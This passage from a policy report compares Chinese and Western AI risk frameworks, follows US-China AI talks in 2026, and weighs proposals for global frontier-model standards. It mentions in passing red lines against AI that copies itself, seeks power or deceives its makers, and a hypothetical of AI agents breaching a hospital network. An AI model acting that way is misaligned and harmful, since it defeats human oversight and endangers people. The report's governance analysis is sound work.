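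The standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, focuses much more on what chatbots say. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

| Risk | Chinese documents | Western documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Governance Framework; Shanghai framework covers biological and chemical risks | European code and American state laws |
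| Cyberattacks | Governance Framework and Shanghai framework | European code and American state laws |
| Loss of control | Governance Framework and Shanghai framework | European code and American state laws |
| Manipulation of the public | Governance Framework and Shanghai framework | European code only |
| Discrimination | Generative AI standard and Governance Framework | Mainly in other laws |
| Threats to the political system or official values | Generative AI standard and Governance Framework | No equivalent |

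The two sides therefore agree most about the most serious harms, but tests for these harms contain the most sensitive material. Tests that would be easy to exchange, such as those for offensive content, cover the subjects the two sides disagree about most.

Some Chinese methods could still be useful elsewhere. TC260's 2024 guidance, which preceded the generative AI standard, requires a service to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, so a developer can't pass by blocking everything. A Korean regulator would reject many of the Chinese questions but could use the same pair of tests without consulting Chinese officials.

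### American and Chinese contact in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of their early contacts modest. The most important was an agreement in November 2024 that humans, not AI, would control the use of nuclear weapons. More than two years then passed without another official AI dialogue, as Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

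Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start new talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead them for the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. One analyst expected the first meeting to seek agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Such agreement would be useful, since even the EU and California define frontier models differently.

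Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). They also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the clearest official commitment so far to share methods.

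The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider but vague agreement on "minimum guardrails". It also reports that the United States tightened its controls on AI chips just before the meeting.

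Neither government has announced a shared test, pass mark or definition. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements about the incident channel didn't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold for alerts, a channel could miss a serious accident or fill up with trivial ones.

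The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and the West. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceives its makers. At a later meeting in Venice, they recommended research on verification. American AI safety researchers also write papers with Chinese colleagues. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 they have written more papers with them than with colleagues from any other foreign country, although most American papers have no foreign co-author.

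Contacts between experts can survive when official ones fail. China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. They can't commit their governments, but they can work out a method that officials might later adopt.

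### An order of decision

A government or developer can ask four questions about each item, stopping at the first "yes". Export controls and secrecy rules may rule out some answers in advance.

1. **Would it be acceptable for everyone to have this?** If so, publish it. An incident definition, a reporting form or general advice on running tests would normally qualify. Publication also lets the rival check the material for backdoors.
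2. **Would it be acceptable for this rival to keep it permanently, though not for everyone to have it?** If so, share it under conditions. An example is an attack that defeats safeguards in both countries' models, which developers on both sides need to fix before criminals find it. The conditions might name the recipients and forbid publication, but a court can't make a rival government delete a file. If a broken promise would be intolerable, the answer to this question is "no".
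3. **Does the method still work without the dangerous details?** If so, share only the method. In the case of the biology test, Britain could explain how to recruit novices, compare them with a group using a search engine and grade their plans. China could then write its own questions. Britain should leave out any elicitation technique that would noticeably improve a Chinese model.
4. **Is there an urgent danger that the rival needs to know about?** If so, send a warning and withhold the rest. "Our agents may have entered your hospital network, and here are the addresses they used" could prevent a crisis without revealing how the agents work.

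If every answer is "no", the item should be withheld. This category includes tests based on classified weapons knowledge and details of how a company protects its model weights. The decision needs a review date because other researchers may publish the same method within months, which would make secrecy pointless.

Before sharing anything under the second or third question, a state should also estimate, if only roughly, whether doing so would lead its rival to use AI in more dangerous ways. The Pakistani precedent is a good reason not to share something that mainly makes a weapon more dependable, but a poor reason to withhold a filter that stops a public chatbot from explaining how to grow a virus.

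## Judging proposals for a global framework built on shared standards

Sharing with a rival means deciding about one item at a time. Several proposals are much more ambitious and would give most of the world the same technical standards for frontier models. They are awkward to compare because one is an academic design, one is a company's policy post and the others come from diplomats. Five tests help:

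1. Who writes the standard? The authors need technical knowledge, but the countries and companies that must follow it should also have a say.
2. Who checks compliance? The checker needs access to the model and independence from its developer.
3. What happens on failure? A named authority should have to do something specific.
4. Who updates the standard, and how quickly? A frontier model can change every month, while the first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act took more than three years.
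5. Whom does it leave out? This includes countries that would have to live with a standard they had no part in writing, and developers that could ignore it.

A proposal can be useful without passing all five. For example, the Network's guidance on automated tests has no penalties, but institutes can still use it.

### The proposals in their authors' terms

The oldest and most detailed proposal is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. The organization would check whether, say, Korea's laws and regulators met minimum international standards, and the Korean regulator would oversee Korean companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries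 specialised chips. The scheme excludes military AI and would start only once governments agreed on minimum standards.

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with 170 countries present. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, co-chaired the session on safety. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Safe, secure and trustworthy AI*, she argued that the world has enough AI principles and needs "a common way to prove they're being implemented". She proposed "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 dialogue: shared terms, comparable risk classifications, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and multilingual test methods. Meanwhile, countries would work towards recognising each other's tests and certificates. She rejected uniform rules, but also said that national context must not excuse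 systems that can't compare evidence.

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A day later, the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

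OpenAI published its plan on the same day, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The company wants the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models. It pays special attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work to develop their successors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports that the work would build on ten national institutes and run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed) and national industry bodies. The standards could cover how much research AI does inside a company, when a human must review that research, and how to classify and report incidents. They "would not be licenses", and each government would decide whether to make them law.

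The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) is the newest text. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November 2026. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, work on rapid alert systems, and create a public repository that could hold attack-testing protocols, benchmarking tools and test results. The developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use.

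### The five tests applied

| Proposal | Who writes it | Who checks | What happens on failure | Updates | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | A new international organisation | The organisation checks countries; national regulators check companies | Loss of trade in AI products and perhaps chips | The organisation | Military AI and uncertified countries |
| Minimal viable interoperability | UN members, from existing frameworks | Nobody yet | Nothing | Next dialogue in 2027 | Formally nobody |
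| Call for Control | Governments, perhaps a new institution | Independent evaluators | States might meet | No timetable | The United States and China |
| OpenAI's plan | National institutes and industry, through a US centre | Each government decides | Each government decides | No timetable | Countries without an institute |
| Paris Declaration | The signatories, with help from the Network | National authorities and independent evaluators | No stated penalty | Must "keep pace" with models, but no timetable | The United States, China, Google and Meta |

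OpenAI's answer to the first test gives one government a lot of influence. Its standards would go through an American centre, and the recent dispute over British access to models suggests that Washington might use that influence. The list of partner institutes in Constantin's account also differs from the Network's membership, adding Germany and India but omitting the European Union. European companies would have less reason to follow a standard written without the EU AI Office, even if it were good.

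Companies would probably do much of the drafting under any of these proposals, which raises the same doubts about legitimacy as Europe's standards committees. OpenAI has helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will write open specifications that turn standards into criteria that outside assessors can check in any jurisdiction. The specifications would be useful to a regulator that can't afford to write its own. But OpenAI would be helping to write the criteria for judging its own models, so the regulator should have someone independent read them before it uses them.

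On the second test, the Call for Control has a gap. It asks companies to develop "mandatory" testing, but a company can't make a test mandatory for its competitors. Only the governments that signed could do that, and they did not promise to. The Paris developers' promise to support independent evaluation applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must be consistent with existing arrangements. A developer that already lets the British institute test its models could probably keep this promise without doing anything new.

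The third test is the hardest for the diplomatic texts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris text lacks enforcement power. CeSIA is right about the text itself, which doesn't mention a fine, an inspection or a deadline. However, domestic law could provide some enforcement. If a developer copied its Paris promises into the safety framework it publishes in New York, the state could penalise it for breaking them.

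Others think the problem is urgency more than enforcement. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, responded to the Call for Control in a statement titled *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). His concern about timing is reasonable, because exploring a new international institution could take years.

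OpenAI has suggested stronger consequences than those in its September plan. In July, Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Losing access to the best models would be a serious penalty, but the supplier's government would have to decide who deserved it. In a memo reported by Gizmodo, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said an international body should make it possible to slow frontier development. Governments should judge the September plan on its own terms, since it doesn't depend on either proposal and a company's separate statements don't bind anyone.

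None of the 2026 proposals includes a convincing plan for updating standards. A simple remedy would be to give every standard an expiry date, perhaps 18 months after publication, so that its authors must review it or let it lapse.

A coalition without the United States and China excludes the two countries where developers build most of the relevant models. Bogantes Zamora told the UN dialogue that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The two countries therefore produced 88% of the total. The Paris Declaration partly gets around this by having companies sign directly. Three large American developers signed without their government, but no Chinese developer did.

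### How a technical standard could become binding worldwide

A standard would have to go through seven steps:

1. Governments agree on terms and on what to measure.
2. A standards body or a group of institutes publishes a method.
3. Governments agree on a limit, such as the test score at which a developer must add safeguards.
4. States promise each other, normally in a treaty, to apply it.
5. Each legislature makes it compulsory for companies.
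6. Regulators check the companies, and an international body checks the regulators.
7. States that fall short lose something they value.

Aviation has gone through all seven. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, adopts standards, member states put them into national law, and the agency audits the results. A state that can't follow a standard may file a formal "difference", so the standards don't fully bind every state. Individual governments impose most of the consequences. In May 2021 the American regulator decided that its Mexican counterpart fell short of the international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023.

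| Proposal | How far it goes |
|---|---|
| Minimal viable interoperability | Step 1 and part of step 2 |
| OpenAI's plan | Step 2, with the rest left to each government |
| Paris Declaration | Promises step 2, then relies on national rules at step 5 |
| Call for Control | Asks for step 2, and for states to explore an institution that could help with steps 3 and 6 |
| Jurisdictional certification | Step 7, but only after governments agree on minimum standards |

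OpenAI cites aviation as a precedent because countries share technical standards there without giving up their authority. But aviation regulators also approve every new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, whereas OpenAI's standards would involve no mandatory review before release. OpenAI leaves governments to decide how to enforce the standards.

The Paris signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised, so the effect depends on the country. In France, developers must already obey the AI Act, so the promise adds little. Britain has no general AI law, so there may be no standard to comply with. The British government could change this quite easily by formally recognising the Network's guidance. Companies that signed would then be bound by their promise to follow it, although nobody could fine them for breaking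 the promise.

Trager and colleagues borrow the idea of certifying countries from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. Their enforcement mechanism is clever. International agreements often fail because each country hopes that others will take on the burden of punishing violators. Under their scheme, a country could lose its own certificate if it failed to restrict trade with uncertified ones, so its easiest choice would be to enforce the rules. Domestic regulators, not foreign inspectors, would deal with the companies, which should reduce the risk of industrial espionage.

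The import ban would be hard to apply because customs officers could not tell from a finished car, for example, whether its engineers used a chatbot from an uncertified country. Certifying AI services and chips would be more practical than tracing AI through every supply chain. The scheme would also need the largest producers to join, because few countries would cut themselves off from both American and Chinese AI.

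Trade law need not prevent such a scheme, but it would affect its design. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The United States had in effect required other countries to copy its programme. After the ruling, it agreed to accept different programmes that worked equally well, and the revised ban survived a challenge in 2001. An AI certificate would therefore be legally safer if it depended on results rather than on whether a country had copied the European or Californian statute.

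### Countries with little testing capacity

Most countries have no AI institute and no frontier developer. Bogantes Zamora cited a preliminary scientific assessment which found that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, are not meaningfully engaged in the main discussions of AI governance. In 2025, the United States held about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China held about 15%. She argued that this concentration also affects which risks get measured, which benchmarks others accept and which institutions count as competent.

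Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Declaration, could for example adopt a common incident definition and reporting form at once, since both cost little. It could require a company selling a chatbot to the government to hand over the safety framework and test reports it had already written for California or Brussels. It could also download a protocol from the planned repository and have local testers adapt it to Krio, the country's most widely spoken language. Two people grading 156 answers each, at five minutes per answer, would spend 26 hours between them. Translation and legal review would take longer, but a small team could finish the project.

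The same team could not check most of a developer's claims about severe risks. It couldn't find out whether a closed model helps novices make pathogens, whether the version on sale is the one described in the test report, or whether thieves could steal the weights. A signed report from another institute would help only if Sierra Leone had some reason to trust that institute. Adopting a European or American standard word for word wouldn't solve this, because the ministry would then have a legal duty to enforce rules but not the staff to do it.

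Kenya's part in the Network shows that a country can contribute a good deal without having a frontier AI developer. In the ten-language exercise, Kenya could provide knowledge of Kiswahili that a laboratory in London would have struggled to supply, and it did not have to run the models itself. It also helped analyse the Network's cybersecurity tests.

These contributions were mostly linguistic and analytical. A seat in the Network doesn't give Kenya access to closed models or a vote on any binding limit. Kenya endorsed the Call for Control, which says every region should have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, but it did not sign the Paris Declaration.

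In February 2024 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, put Kenya on its list of countries under increased monitoring, although Kenya was not a member. A listing can make foreign banks more cautious about a country. The task force is one of the models for jurisdictional certification, so a badly designed AI scheme could treat poorer countries the same way. Trager and colleagues want states without frontier developers to have seats on the proposed AI organisation's board, and would let the organisation monitor companies for governments that ask. This would give Sierra Leone a tester, but the country would still depend on someone else's judgement.

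Money for attending meetings matters too. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, writing with Bogantes Zamora, calls for a trust fund like the one that supports the UN's climate panel. They also want small groups of countries to run joint regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, and publish the results. A country with two AI specialists would learn more from one such trial than from attending a conference.

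### The case against global standards

Some critics think the science is too immature for global standards. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* accepts that safety standards for frontier models seem important but opposes imposing them now, because its author doubts that policymakers could design them well. The Network's joint tests support some of this caution, because small choices of method changed the scores. A bad global standard would mislead every country instead of just one, and dozens of governments would have to agree to correct it.

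The science of AI is still immature, which is a good reason not to set a worldwide pass mark for biological misuse today. But it hardly justifies delaying simpler standards. Countries can already agree that a test report should name the model version, list the settings and give a margin of error.

A second objection is that different rules let countries learn from each other. China requires visible labels on AI-generated images and California does not, so researchers may eventually find out which approach protects people better, which they couldn't do if both followed one standard. Variety also protects against shared mistakes. Suppose three regulators each have a 30% chance of overlooking a dangerous ability in a model. If their methods are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If all three use the same flawed test, the chance is close to 30%.

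The calculation assumes that the regulators don't copy each other and that the one that finds the danger tells the rest. The Boeing 737 MAX showed how easily two approvals can rest on the same unchecked work. Learning from differences between countries' rules also works best when mistakes are small. A country can repeal a labelling rule that fails, but it can't recall model weights that people around the world have already downloaded.

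Countries also need comparable results to learn from each other, so it would be better for them to try different rules but measure the results in the same way. If China counts complaints about deepfakes and California counts court cases, they may learn nothing from a decade of different rules. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal policy blurs the difference between sharing measurements and sharing rules. It calls the American states "laboratories of democracy" that should develop harmonised safety laws, but states with the same laws won't learn much by comparing their results.

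Differences in values are harder to resolve. Governments disagree about political speech, privacy and how much risk to accept, and a global standard could write one government's preferences into other countries' laws. Even when frameworks use the same word, they can mean different things by it. At the UN dialogue, Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys said his company had used AI to match the requirements of different frameworks, with poor results. In his example, an ISO text uses "transparency" to mean that a company can explain its model, while under the EU's AI Act it means that the company has logs and other evidence. He concluded that anyone matching two frameworks must compare the individual controls.

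Japan's experience was more encouraging. Its representative, Yoichi Iida, said that a comparison of the Hiroshima framework with one from ASEAN, the group of South-East Asian countries, found far more common ground than gaps. He attributed many of the gaps to social and cultural differences. However, both frameworks are voluntary, and governments agree more easily on documents that don't bind them.

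The last objection is that large firms gain most from global standards. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 10% for one with $50 million. Large firms can also send staff to every drafting meeting and steer the text towards what they already do. OpenAI wrote one of the proposals, signed another and helped found a body to write assessment criteria. Two of the certification scheme's twelve authors worked at Microsoft. OpenAI says that the standards should not favour particular companies or business models, and that developers of open models should take part, but rules on voting and conflicts of interest are still needed.

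A lack of common standards also hurts small firms. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, warned that fragmented rules burden small companies and developers from poor countries, which may be unable to deal with several regimes. He added that some developers may move to places with weak oversight. A size threshold, like California's $500 million, can spare small companies the heaviest duties, but it doesn't stop large ones from dominating the committee.

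### Common measurements, national limits

Agreeing on measurements but letting each country set its own limits would answer much of this criticism. Britain, South Korea and Kenya would describe a model's abilities in the same terms, and each would decide what to allow. Their differences in values would be visible in the limits they set, and a change in the science would require new measurements but not a new treaty.

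A recent proposal shows both the appeal of this division and its difficulty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that in November 2026 Pachocki suggested industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as a shared metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each of the *N* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens, so a lower number is better. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate it with little computation.

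Even this simple measurement needs a detailed standard. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each giving it a total log probability of −3,000. If one model splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their perplexities are exp(2.5) and exp(2), or about 12.2 and 7.4. The second looks much better only because it cuts words into smaller pieces. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference. The institutes would also have to keep the passage secret, since a developer could train on it, and perplexity wouldn't show what a model can do once it has tools.

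Technical experts could solve most of these problems, but they could not decide which perplexity is too low to permit, because that depends on how much risk people will accept for the benefits of a better model. Each country could set its own limit for products sold within its borders. Governments would have to agree on the limit as well as the measurement when a model allowed in one country can be downloaded anywhere, or when AI research that goes wrong inside a company could affect people elsewhere. OpenAI now advocates compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.
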